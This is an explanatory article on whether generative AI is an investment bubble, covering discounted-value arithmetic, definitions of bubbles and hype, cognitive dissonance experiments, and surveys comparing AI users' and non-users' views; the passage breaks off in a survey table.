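# Is generative AI a bubble? Hype, cognitive dissonance and the evidence of real usefulness

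## What a bubble is, and why a useful technology can be in one

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or sound in answer to a written request. It reached the general public in late 2022 with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. Four years later, more than a billion people use generative AI, companies are spending record sums on the data centres and chips that run it, and investors value the firms involved on the expectation of very large profits. Whether this is a bubble is a question about prices. Showing that the technology works, or that it doesn't, does not settle what the shares are worth, though people often argue as if it did.

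### Fundamental value

A share is a claim on cash that a company will pay out in future. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar can earn interest in the meantime and because next year's may never arrive. So economists shrink each expected payment according to how long the owner must wait and how risky it is, and then add the payments up. They call the sum the asset's fundamental value:

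P = CF₁/(1 + r) + CF₂/(1 + r)² + CF₃/(1 + r)³ + …

or, in short, P = Σ CFₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ. CFₜ is the cash that the owner can expect in year t, r is the yearly return that investors demand for waiting and for bearing the risk, and P is the price at which a buyer pays exactly what the asset is worth. With r at 10 per cent, $100 due next year is worth $90.91 today. The same $100 due in thirty years is worth $5.73.

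If the payments grow at a constant yearly rate g, lower than r, the sum simplifies to CF₁/(r − g), and the result depends heavily on g. With r at 10 per cent, a company that will pay its owners $1 billion next year is worth about $14 billion if the payments grow by 3 per cent a year for ever, $20 billion if they grow by 5 per cent, and $50 billion if they grow by 8 per cent. Nobody can yet observe the growth rate of the 2040s, so two careful analysts can reach values that differ by a factor of three without either making a mistake.

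AI companies are especially hard to value. In Pomona College's *Economics Professor Gary Smith Warns About AI Bubble*, Smith says that their shares should be valued like any others, by discounting future profits, but that for most of them those profits are distant and highly uncertain, if they come at all. The same problem arises outside technology. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, gives the example of a house, whose value depends on the rent its location will command in 20, 50 or 100 years. The article still defends the concept of fundamental value, because central banks make good use of other quantities that nobody can observe, such as the output an economy would produce if all prices adjusted freely.

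### What economists mean by a bubble

The usual definition of a bubble starts from the gap between price and value. In *Bubbles*, Brunnermeier (2008) applies the word to prices that exceed fundamental value because current owners believe they can resell at a still higher price. The historian Charles Kindleberger had used it for a rapid, unsustainable price rise that ends in collapse. *Why Bubbles Occur* explains that theorists moved away from Kindleberger's definition because one event may raise demand for an asset and an unrelated event may lower it again, and because many steep rises never reverse. Robert Shiller, in *Speculative Asset Prices*, emphasizes psychology instead. News of rising prices excites investors, and as the excitement spreads from person to person, it amplifies stories that might justify the rise.

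Economists agree less about what "bubble" means than they tend to claim. *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025), a survey of definitions, quotes two papers that give different accounts of what "most economists" mean by the term.

For AI, a workable definition of a bubble is a period in which an asset's price is well above the value of the income an investor can reasonably expect from it, because buyers hope to sell at a higher price or have mistaken expectations. A crash doesn't prove that there was a bubble, since a reasonable investment can still fail. Suppose a share has a one in ten chance of being worth $1,000 next week and is otherwise worthless. A price of $100 is fair, even though a buyer has a nine in ten chance of losing everything. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, applies the same reasoning to Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in a conversation that Krugman published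 as *bubbel trubbel* (2026). He argues that even a modest probability that Anthropic comes to dominate everything could justify its valuation. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument would also justify almost any price, since nobody can check a small probability of an enormous payoff.

Some economists would rather drop the word. Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel prize for work on how markets price assets, defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", a definition quoted by Robin Greenwood and two colleagues (2018), who then test his view on past share prices. If nobody can predict the decline, Fama sees nothing to study. "What's the testable proposition?" he asks in Chief Investment Officer's *You Can’t Spot a Bubble, So Don’t Even Try, Says Eugene Fama*. A definition based on value avoids part of this objection, because it doesn't depend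 on when, or whether, the price will fall. But as Wang and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, any test for overpricing also tests the analyst's own model of the right price, so an AI share may look overpriced only because the model left something out.

### Hype

A bubble concerns what people pay, while hype consists of public claims about a technology's future that run ahead of the evidence and attract money, attention or users. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes how such promises give investors the impression that the window of opportunity is closing fast, which pushes them to commit money before they can check the claims. He uses the term "deep hype" for promises about a future so remote and vague that nobody can test them now. Other writers also count exaggeration about what systems can already do as hype; *Strategic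 Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) quotes a definition of hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance".

In the formula, hype can raise the cash flows that investors expect, especially distant ones. But it can fail to do so, and prices can be high without it. Landoni and Wang, in *Is the stock market really in an "AI bubble"?*, found that American shares outside the big technology companies traded at even more extreme multiples of earnings than the market as a whole. They attributed this partly to low real interest rates, which reduce r. A claim can also go beyond the evidence when it is made and later prove true. A company's exaggeration is therefore weak evidence about whether its shares are overpriced.

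### Three questions that people run together

AI can help the person who uses it without raising output by more than it costs, and it can do both without giving investors their money back plus a return that compensates for the risk. A clerk may finish a report an hour sooner, but the employer gains nothing if a colleague spends that hour checking it or if the computing bill exceeds the wages saved. Even when the employer does gain, the company that sold the software may receive very little of the money.

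An invented example shows how that last case can arise. A firm spends $200 million building a program that does the bookkeeping for small businesses. It signs up 100,000 customers and saves each of them $1,000 a year. It charges each customer $600 a year and spends $100 of that on running the program, so it earns $50 million a year. Investors assume that these earnings will last for ever. At a required return of 10 per cent, that makes the firm worth $500 million, so they pay that much for the shares.

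After two years, a rival spends $200 million of its own and releases a program that is just as good. The two firms undercut each other until the fee falls to $150, and each ends up with half the customers.

| Yearly gain | Before the rival | After the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' savings, after fees | $40 million | $85 million |
| Profit of the software firms | $50 million | $5 million |
| Total | $90 million | $90 million |

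The program is as useful as ever. Its benefits to the economy, $90 million a year, are worth $900 million at the same 10 per cent discount rate, well over the $400 million that the two firms spent on building. But more of those benefits now go to customers and less to the firms. The first firm collects two good years and then $2.5 million a year. At the start, that income was worth about $107 million, so anyone who paid $500 million for the shares has lost almost four fifths of it.

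Landoni and Wang distinguish between investors pricing a technology too optimistically and firms building too much of it. Both happened in the example, since the firm spent $200 million to obtain $107 million. If the program had cost only $80 million to build, the firm would have invested wisely, but its shareholders would still have overpaid.

Whether the $500 million price was a bubble depends on what buyers could have known. If a rival had an even chance of appearing, the shares were worth about $300 million, halfway between their values with and without a rival. If everyone in the trade could see the rival coming, the shares were worth $107 million. If buyers had good reason to think that no rival could copy the program, $500 million was a fair price, even though they lost money.

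NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators in American business since the Second World War kept about 2.2 per cent of the total gains from their innovations. The rest went mostly to customers, through lower prices. Nordhaus then applied the estimate to the computing, software and telecommunications companies of the late 1990s. If those companies could have kept 90 per cent of the gains they created, their combined value should have risen by some $6 trillion, which is close to what the stock market added between 1995 and 2000. At the historical rate, the increase should have been about $400 billion. On Nordhaus's reading, part of that bubble came from investors who judged the technology correctly but overestimated how much of the gains the companies would keep. The 2.2 per cent is an average over decades and very different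 industries (drug companies with strong patents keep far more), so it can't be applied directly to AI. Still, anyone who assumes that the inventors will keep most of the value needs evidence for it.

Furman sees little to stop customers from switching between chatbot companies. Google was able to take 90 per cent of the search market, but a dissatisfied Claude user can get instructions from Claude itself for moving to ChatGPT. He thinks better models may not help these companies either, because as the newest models improve, more people find that an older one is good enough.

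Wang and Chen argue for asking separately whether there is a bubble in chips, cloud computing, data centres, the labs that train the models, and the applications built on them. In their reading, the large public suppliers of infrastructure already have revenue and high margins to support their share prices, while highly valued private labs, application firms with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects look more like a bubble. Smith compares the industry to a gold rush, where the most reliable profits come from selling the mining equipment. A chip maker is paid on delivery even if the data centre that bought the chips never earns back its cost, but the chip maker's share price may still depend on orders continuing.

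### Where things stood in December 2026

Generative AI is clearly in wide use. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026, up from 900 million in February, according to OpenAI figures in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief relaying a Bloomberg report. More than 100 million of those users pay, or roughly one in twelve. The rest evidently find the product worth their time, but we can't tell from their use what they would pay for it.

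AI systems can also do substantial work. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the best public models succeed about half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Spending has grown as the models have improved. Goldman Sachs projected that global capital spending on AI would exceed $1 trillion in 2026, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?*, and Anthropic's initial public offering in November was the largest on record.

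Economists looking at these facts disagree, and several hold mixed views. Jared Bernstein, in the conversation with Krugman, calls AI "probably a bubble" but also expects it to raise productivity significantly, perhaps transformationally. These views are compatible because whether AI is a bubble and whether it will raise productivity are separate questions. Krugman says he is surprisingly uncertain. Furman wouldn't be surprised by a bubble but refuses to call one, because he called one in Tesla's shares in April 2017 and they have since risen about 2,000 per cent. When Chicago Booth's panel of finance experts considered whether the money invested in AI endangers the wider economy, John Cochrane of Stanford disagreed, seeing larger dangers in wars and financial crises that hit many industries at once. Steve Kaplan of Chicago agreed that the risk was probably there but thought it well worth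 taking.

Surveys of larger groups also find optimism about AI's usefulness alongside concern about its finances. NABE's *Economic Policy Survey* (2026) describes the 151 American business economists it surveyed in September as optimistic about AI's potential to boost productivity and increasingly attentive to the risks in how companies finance the infrastructure. A year earlier, OODA Loop's *Companies Overpaying for AI Add to Bubble Risks, Survey Shows* reported a poll of 149 people in which more than two thirds expected AI's boost to company results to last. About as many thought the returns did not justify what firms were spending on AI.

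Some forecasters give dates for a downturn. Ma (2026), in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*, reports that the consultancy Capital Economics expects AI investment to slow in 2027 and fall in 2028. It expects the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to end 2027 about 17 per cent below its peak of early October 2026. A fall of that size would be consistent with a bubble, but equally with investors changing their expectations about interest rates or growth.

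### What each kind of evidence can answer

| Evidence | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on belief | Whether acting in a certain way changes what people think of the act | Whether this happens to people who use AI |
| Opinion surveys | Whether users criticise AI less than non-users do | Whether use shaped the opinion or the opinion led to the use |
| Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the tool | Whether AI saves time on particular tasks, and whether users can tell | Whether an employer or a seller profits |
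| Workplace surveys and records | Whether gains survive in ordinary work | Whether AI caused them, since firms choose whether to adopt it |
| National statistics | Whether output per hour is growing faster | How much of any change AI accounts for |
| Economic theory | How a price can stay above value, even among rational investors | Whether AI prices have done so |
| Tests of share prices | Whether prices behave as they did before past crashes | Whether profits will catch up with prices |
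| Company accounts | What firms spend, earn and owe | Future sales, and how long the chips will last |
| History | How investors fared with earlier useful technologies, such as railways and the internet | Whether AI will follow the same course |

Wang and Chen conclude that no single test can determine whether generative AI is a bubble. A discounted cash flow valuation depends on its assumptions. A statistical test can find that prices are rising explosively without showing that anyone is being irrational, and measures of investor mood detect hype but give no information about value. As of May 2026, they judge generative AI to be a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of it. They base this judgment more on a framework and a review of other people's evidence than on new tests, so it is only as reliable as that evidence.

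The experiments on belief differ from everything else in the table because they concern the people who report on AI. Much of what the public hears about AI's usefulness comes from people who use it every day. If using a tool makes people reluctant to find fault with it, their reports are less reliable than they seem, and so are the surveys and valuations based on them.

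## The argument that using AI silences criticism, and what psychology experiments show

The usual reason for suspecting AI's users of going easy on it is cognitive dissonance: the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict, or of acting against one's beliefs. According to the theory, people often relieve the discomfort by changing a belief. Applied to AI, the argument has five steps:

1. Many people use AI every day.
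2. Many of them also have doubts about the industry. They may think that it takes writers' work without paying, uses too much electricity or makes inflated promises.
3. Using a product while distrusting the companies behind it is uncomfortable.
4. Dropping the doubt is easier than giving up the tool.
5. So users criticise the industry less than they otherwise would, and hype goes unchecked.

This argument is appealing partly because it doesn't require anyone to lie or take money. But it depends heavily on people who use AI giving up their doubts about it, and they can deal with the conflict between their use and their doubts in other ways.

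### Critics who keep using AI

*Cognitive dissonance and Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay by Labourdette (2025), starts from the same conflict but reaches a different conclusion. He thinks people keep using ChatGPT because they would be less efficient than its adopters if they refused it. Yet they still denounce the technology companies with "disconcerting intellectual ease" while using the companies' products daily, and they build justifications that let them live with the inconsistency. He sees plenty of this criticism and complains that it is hypocritical.

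He offers observations but no data. Still, anyone who relies on users' reports needs to know whether users drop their criticisms or keep them while acting inconsistently. Users who drop their criticisms give reports that are too favorable, while those who keep them may give accurate reports but not act on them. Subscription revenue doesn't show the difference, because a subscriber who complains pays the same as one who doesn't.

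Molly White kept criticising AI after she began using it, as she explains in *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* White, already known for criticising blockchains, got mediocre results from her first tests of chatbots and dismissed them. With more practice she found them useful for proofreading, writing short pieces of code and recalling words she had forgotten, and compared them to an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern. She still concluded that the benefits were small compared with the drawbacks, which included electricity use, badly paid data work and disinformation. She wrote in 2024, and the models have improved enormously since, so a user today might rate the benefits much higher but could still think the drawbacks outweigh them.

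White's opinion of the tools rose as she used them, but the most likely reason is that she learned what they could do. She also reports a "lingering guilt" about using them, so her discomfort did not make her drop her objection. She thinks critics who dismiss AI outright weaken their case, because readers who have benefited from it know the dismissal is wrong. If she is right, using AI may make some critics more persuasive.

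In a guest post for VentureBeat, the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg calls the bubble story "a societal defense mechanism". He argues that people can't bear the prospect of machines out-thinking them, so they tell themselves that progress is faltering. As evidence that it isn't, he cites a McKinsey figure that 20 per cent of organisations already get tangible value from generative AI and a Deloitte survey in which 85 per cent had raised their AI investment in 2025. Neither figure shows whether AI shares are overpriced, and investment also rises during a bubble. Like the dissonance argument, Rosenberg's gives a reason someone might want to hold a belief but doesn't establish whether the belief is true.

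### Whether users can judge for themselves

Another reason to distrust users' reports doesn't depend on inner conflict. The blogger Baldur Bjarnason argues in *Avoiding generative models is the rational and responsible thing to do* that people can't find out whether AI helps by trying it. His argument has four parts.

He argues first that one person's experience with a chatbot can't reveal its effect on an organisation or a society, because chatbots trigger biases that cloud judgement, their results vary from one attempt to the next, and their harms, like those of medicines, fall unevenly. Second, he considers most research on software and productivity to be marketing, and thinks most people in technology aren't equipped to recognise it as such. Third, he says so many universities, governments and companies have committed themselves to AI that even an unbiased researcher has a biased manager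 or funder. Since outsiders can't measure the bias in any particular study, he thinks they should assume it in all of them. Finally, he argues that people who half-understand something fall back on the judgement of peers and authorities, who in this case are probably wrong or biased themselves. He compares the outcome to a homeopathic superstition and advises waiting until the bubble pops.

Bjarnason's best point is the comparison with medicines. A patient who recovers after taking a pill can't know what would have happened without it, and a programmer who finishes a job with AI can't know how it would have gone without AI. Medical researchers dealt with this problem by running randomised trials. Researchers have now run them on AI, including some that compare the time users thought they had saved with the time they actually saved. The third part of Bjarnason's argument implies that we should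 distrust those trials too. But if the boom biases every study, nobody can rely on the discouraging ones either, and no result could count against him. The argument also assumes that AI is a bubble. It gives good reasons to discount testimonials, but much weaker ones to avoid AI.

It also complicates the case for dissonance. An enthusiast who has never doubted the industry can still misjudge how much time a chatbot saves, so a user's mistaken praise is not evidence of suppressed doubts.

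### Festinger's theory

The American psychologist Leon Festinger published the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. In the summary given by *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction*, people feel discomfort when related thoughts conflict, try to reduce it, and avoid information that would make it worse. The example there is someone who strongly disapproves of the meat industry and is eating pork chops at a family dinner. How much discomfort the diner feels depends on the balance between the thoughts that conflict with the behaviour and those that support it, with important thoughts counting for more:

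dissonance = weight of conflicting thoughts ÷ weight of supporting thoughts

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI user's doubts about the industry weigh 4 and her reasons for using AI weigh 8, a ratio of 0.5. She can lower the ratio to 0.25 by talking herself out of half her doubts, or by adding reasons until their weight doubles: her employer expects it, her colleagues all do it, she would fall behind. If she adds reasons, her doubts still weigh 4, and she can voice them as loudly as before.

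*Looking for Someone to Blame*, a 2013 study of investors by Chang, Solomon and Westerfield, lists three ways to resolve a conflict between thoughts: changing one of them, changing how much it matters, or adding another that softens the clash. Only some of these would weaken criticism. The outcome depends largely on which thought is hardest to change, because people tend to adjust the others to fit it. A programmer whose job now depends on AI may well find it hardest to give up using it, while a campaigner known for opposing AI is more likely to hold on to that opposition.

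FORRT's open textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance* explains that Festinger's original theory covered all these responses, but that researchers soon concentrated on attitude change. Researchers typically give participants one way to relieve the discomfort and measure whether they take it. This can show that people sometimes change their minds, but not how often they would if they could choose among several ways to relieve the discomfort.

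### The experiments, and which of them resemble using AI

In an *induced-compliance* experiment, researchers get people to act against their opinions and then measure those opinions. In the classic version, from 1959, Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith had students do two long, monotonous tasks. The experimenter then asked each student to persuade another that the tasks were enjoyable, for either $1 or $20. *When numbers fail* recounts that the students paid $20 rated the tasks as less enjoyable than the students paid $1 did. This surprised psychologists, who expected larger rewards to change attitudes more. Festinger argued that $20 was reason enough to tell a fib, while students who told it for $1 lacked that excuse and could feel better by deciding that the tasks hadn't been so dull.

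*Free-choice* experiments ask people to choose between two things that they have rated about equally. Afterwards, people rate the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower (Salti, El Karoui and colleagues, 2014, *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*). But in 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen found a serious flaw in the design. Someone who slightly prefers a mug to a lamp might rate both at 5, because ratings are imprecise, and then choose the mug. When she rates them again, she is likely to put the mug a little higher because she liked it more all along, so a gap appears even though her preferences haven't changed. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, complained that researchers were still publishing studies with the old design and ignoring the criticism.

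*Effort justification* is the tendency to value something more after suffering to get it. Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills tested it in 1959 by putting people through an unpleasant initiation to join a dull discussion group.

Everyday AI use has something in common with all three designs. Someone who has picked Claude over ChatGPT has made a free choice, and someone who has spent months learning to get good results has put in effort. Those two designs would lead us to expect inflated opinions of the tool, but we can infer little from them about opinions of the industry. Induced compliance is the closest match for opinions of the industry, since the user is acting against a belief.

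The experiment doesn't fit the argument well, though. A person who saves hours each week with AI is like the student paid $20. The benefit is reason enough to use it, so there is little discomfort to relieve. A person whose employer insists on AI has an excuse too. By Festinger's logic, the pressure to think better of the industry should fall mostly on people who use AI voluntarily and get little out of it, and they could also stop most easily.

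Another design, induced hypocrisy, comes closer to the situation of a critic who uses AI. *Vicarious Dissonance*, a pooled analysis of earlier studies, lists it as one of the three main designs, alongside free choice and induced compliance. Researchers ask people to speak up for a standard and then remind them of times they broke it. Participants have tended to respond by following the standard more closely. A critic of AI who responded the same way would use it less and criticise it as much as before.

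### The experiment in 39 laboratories

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of induced compliance. It adapted a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper in which 30 students, ten to a group, wrote essays about banning alcohol on campus. Students who had freely agreed to argue against their own view changed it by far the most. The 1983 effect was 2.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), more than five times the typical effect in social psychology. Effects that large from groups that small often shrink in replications.

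For the new version, 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students. At nearly all the laboratories, students read that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees. Each student was then randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first group had to write arguments for the rise, and the experimenter simply told them to begin. The second had the same task, but the experimenter reminded them that it was voluntary, waited for them to agree and had them sign a form. The third, also reminded that they could refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into. Afterwards, everyone rated their agreement with a fee rise from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). Most had answered the same question at least a week earlier.

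Vaidis and colleagues excluded students who had guessed the study's purpose or were about to leave the university, and one laboratory that lost more than half of its participants. That left 3,822 students.

| What students did | How free they felt to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Average change since the earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for it, reminded they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
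| Argued for it on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies, reminded they could refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The reminder made students feel much freer, but it had no visible effect on their opinions (a difference of −0.03 standard deviations, well within the range of chance). The content of the essay did matter. Students who freely argued for the rise ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favourable to it than those who wrote about something else.

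This effect is real but small. After arguing for higher fees, the average student still firmly opposed them, scoring 2.6 out of 9. If using AI shifted opinions of the industry by the same amount, most critics would still disapprove of it.

It isn't clear that discomfort caused even this shift. Students who argued against their own view reported feeling more conflicted, at about 2.6 on a five-point scale compared with 1.9 for the others. But among those who had freely agreed to argue for the rise, the students who felt most conflicted were the least favourable to it afterwards. Vaidis and colleagues are cautious about this result because they hadn't designed the study to examine feelings. Students also rated their discomfort after giving their opinion, and someone who has just accepted an idea may forget how uneasy it made them.

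Self-persuasion is the main rival explanation. Students who spend five minutes thinking up reasons for higher fees may find some of those reasons convincing. If this produced the half-point shift, the experiment doesn't apply to ordinary AI users, because a person who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email isn't making a case for the AI industry. It might apply to managers who have to persuade their staff to use AI.

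### The dispute over the theory

Willem Sleegers and David Vaidis, the replication's two lead authors, emphasised different halves of the result. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers says that the effect of the essay "tends to support the core hypothesis" of the theory, while Vaidis says that the overall results call into question whether induced compliance provides robust evidence for it.

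Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data by how free students reported feeling instead of by whether they had received the reminder. Students who argued for the policy moved towards it only if they reported a high degree of freedom, as the theory predicts. But the experiment didn't randomly assign how free students felt. The question about freedom also came after the question about fees, so students who had warmed to the policy may have concluded that they must have written willingly.

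The argument reached the general public in December 2025, when *The New Yorker* ran an article on whether cognitive dissonance was "actually a thing". The psychologist Eddie Harmon-Jones and his co-author Cindy Harmon-Jones replied in QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026). They point out that students who were instructed to write still felt moderately free, so it's unsurprising that their attitudes changed too. That is fair, but if freedom matters as much as textbooks have taught, a two-point gap in felt freedom should have made some difference. They also ask why anyone would replicate the 1983 paper, which found the attitude change in only one of its two studies, and cite thousands of other experiments that support the theory.

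Those thousands of studies are weak evidence if journals rarely published failures. Replication Index's *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods—And Originals Don’t?*, a reply to an earlier paper by Harmon-Jones and colleagues, points out that social psychology journals report significant results at an unusually high rate, one that small studies couldn't plausibly have produced. The free-choice studies are another reason for caution, because decades of them shared a flaw.

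The theory's founding story has held up less well than its experiments. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue believers. Neither came, and according to the book, the believers then grew more convinced and began to seek converts, which they had previously avoided.

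Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, went through the researchers' newly opened papers and found otherwise. The group had been recruiting for months through letters to editors, magazine articles and plans for a book. Martin believed that aliens had ordered her to spread the word. After the flood failed to arrive, she recanted and the group broke up. The researchers had also interfered. The believers took Riecken for a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. That night he pressed them to admit that the prophecy had failed, then came back and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message explaining away the failure only after that announcement.

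Harmon-Jones answers that the theory never implied that believers always become more committed or that the effect lasts. He cites a 1975 experiment in which Christians read an article denying that Jesus was the son of God. Those who accepted the article as true then expressed stronger belief in his divinity. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, rightly argues that a flawed founding study doesn't refute the phenomenon, but the laboratory evidence now has to be judged on its own. Martin's followers were disappointed and left, so their case no longer supports the expectation that AI's believers will grow more convinced with each missed forecast.

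### What dissonance does to investors

Investors also face a conflict when they lose money on something they chose to buy. In work published in 1997, William Goetzmann and Nadav Peles studied how people remember such choices. According to The Irish Times' *Dodgy memories lead to dodgy investments*, investors who had a choice of fund overestimated their returns by 8.58 percentage points, compared with 2.36 points for those who had no choice. Someone whose chosen fund gained 5 per cent would typically remember a gain of nearly 14. Choice seems to matter here, unlike in the 39 laboratories. But investors weren't randomly assigned to have a choice, and people also tend to remember gains better than losses, which may have nothing to do with discomfort.

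Chang and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to showing a cause. They wanted to explain the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell shares that have risen more readily than shares that have fallen. They argue that selling at a loss means admitting a mistake, but that investors in an actively managed fund can blame the manager instead. If so, the tendency should reverse for these funds, and in brokerage records it did, even among people who held both shares and funds. Index funds, whose managers make few decisions, showed no clear effect in either direction.

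In the experiment, undergraduates traded real shares or funds online for 12 weeks and had to give a reason for each purchase. For some students, chosen at random, the website displayed that reason again when they went to sell. The reminder contained no news about the investment, but it made students with shares more likely to keep their losing investments and students with funds more likely to sell theirs. It is hard to see how learning could explain these opposite effects. For another randomly chosen group, the website replaced "buy" and "sell" with "hire" and "fire" and linked to the fund managers' biographies. These students became even more inclined to sell losing funds.

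This is better evidence than most that dissonance affects behaviour, although Chang and colleagues infer investors' discomfort from their trades. If the result carries over to AI, people who picked a chip maker's shares themselves may hold them too long in a crash, while people who bought an AI fund may rush to sell. Neither tendency would help inflate a bubble, because most purchases rise in value during a boom and, as Chang and colleagues note, an investor whose purchase has risen has no conflict to reconcile.

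In *Bubble Investors*, Dhar and Goetzmann (2005) studied what buyers think during a boom by surveying people who had bought shares in a telecommunications company at least once in 1999 or 2000, around the peak of the internet boom. A significant fraction held beliefs at odds with the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect the available information. The study didn't test for dissonance, but an investor who sincerely thinks the market has missed something can overpay without any inner conflict.

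### Twenty students and their reasons

Kim, Toyama and colleagues (2026), in *It's OK Because*, studied how AI users justify themselves. They interviewed 20 undergraduates from 12 American universities, all of whom used AI for writing assignments at least sometimes, and went through their chat logs and course rules with them. They counted 23 justifications and sorted them into six classes.

| Class of justification | Examples |
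|---|---|
| Nobody is harmed | AI isn't a person, so copying from it robs no author |
| AI contributed little | The assignment was busywork; the university's writing centre gives the same help |
| The student contributed first | The ideas, sources or instructions were the student's own |
| The student contributed afterwards | The student paraphrased or checked the text, or it sounds like the student's writing |
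| The student isn't responsible | Everyone does it; instructors don't care; the rules are unclear |
| The result is good | It saves time, reads better or earns a higher grade |

In interviews of about an hour, 15 of the 20 students switched from one justification to another or contradicted themselves. Chat logs showed that two students who thought copying and pasting was wrong had done it without realising.

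Several students kept using AI while still objecting to it. One described wanting to obey a teacher who had banned AI completely, using it anyway and feeling real distress. Another called hiding AI use from such a teacher "definitely unethical, even though I still do it". Others weighed their scruples against an approaching exam and decided to use AI. The argument fails for this last group because they didn't describe much of the lasting distress that is supposed to make people change their beliefs.

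A study of this size can show that such reasoning exists and how varied it is, but not how common it is among students or users in general. Kim and colleagues interviewed only users and had no record of what the students thought before they took up AI, so we can't tell whether using it softened their views. The hour-long interviews may also have prompted justifications that the students wouldn't otherwise have thought of. The students were worrying about cheating, and deciding that it's fine to paste in a paragraph doesn't imply a view on whether OpenAI treats authors fairly or is worth its price.

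### Which steps have support

Many people clearly use AI, although OpenAI reports weekly users and the argument is about daily use. Opinion polls can show whether many of them also distrust the industry. Some users, including White and several of the students, are uncomfortable using AI while distrusting the industry, but it doesn't bother others.

The claim that users then drop their doubts has the least evidence behind it. The best experimental support is a half-point shift on a nine-point scale among students who had been writing arguments for the other side, which AI users seldom do. Under Festinger's theory, a user who is well rewarded for using AI would feel little discomfort, and could relieve it in several ways without giving up the doubt. A small softening of doubts across a billion people could still matter, but so far that effect is conjecture.

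Even if using AI did make people less critical of it, others could still challenge the hype. Bjarnason avoids the tools and criticises them freely, and rivals, regulators and investors who bet on prices falling can do the same. Hype is also mostly about the future, and using today's chatbots gives people no special authority on that. Economists have models in which people believe what it is in their interest to believe, but these apply more naturally to shareholders than to someone with a $20 subscription.

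A direct test would recruit people who distrust the industry, give AI tools to a randomly chosen half, and ask everyone their views of the industry before and some months after. None of the studies described here did that. Polls can compare people who already use AI with people who don't, but someone who learned that the tools were better than expected, as White did, would look the same in a poll as someone who had suppressed a doubt.

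## Opinion surveys: are people who use AI less critical of it?

If using AI leads people to drop their doubts about it, users should be less critical than non-users, people should become less critical after they start using it, and criticism should fall across the population as use spreads. Polls support the first prediction on some questions and contradict it on others. There is little evidence for the second, though one randomised trial gives it some support. The third has the least support, because Americans are about as worried about AI as they were in 2023, although the share who use ChatGPT has more than doubled.

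### Users and non-users

In September 2025, American University's Sine Institute surveyed 1,214 Americans aged 18 to 34. Among regular users of AI, 44 per cent believed it would limit their future job opportunities, compared with 71 per cent of those who had never tried it, according to Axios' *AI users see brighter job futures, study says*. This 27-point gap is in the direction the dissonance argument predicts.

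German workers showed the opposite pattern a year earlier. *The hype surrounding generative AI is levelling off* describes a survey of 1,500 internet users by bidt, a Bavarian research institute. Of those who used generative AI in their jobs, 58 per cent expected some of their tasks to be automated, compared with 39 per cent of those who didn't use it.

An accountant may be glad to hand data entry over to AI, but losing a job is usually bad news. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked American workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. People who used it at work put the chance at 25 per cent on average, and people who didn't put it at 18 per cent. Among users, those who used it ten hours more a week put the chance 3.2 percentage points higher on average, even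 when compared with workers of similar background in the same broad occupation. Hartley and colleagues think people learn from using AI how much of their job it can do. More fearful users were more likely to have it write programs, and less fearful users were more likely to have it help with writing.

A worker who expects AI to take her job by 2028 is hardly resisting hype, though, since she has accepted much of what the industry promises. Pollsters mostly ask whether AI will do harm, and people can answer yes because they think it works extremely well. These surveys give no figures on the separate question of whether users think AI companies exaggerate or are worth their share price.

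The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026, provides the most detailed comparison. It defines heavy users as people who used AI "many times" or almost every day in the past month, and light users as those who used it less than that.

| View | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
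| Its impact on education will be negative | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Its impact on children's safety online will be negative | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Its impact on jobs will be negative | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Its impact on privacy will be negative | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Opposes new data centres nearby | 64% | 60% | 60% |

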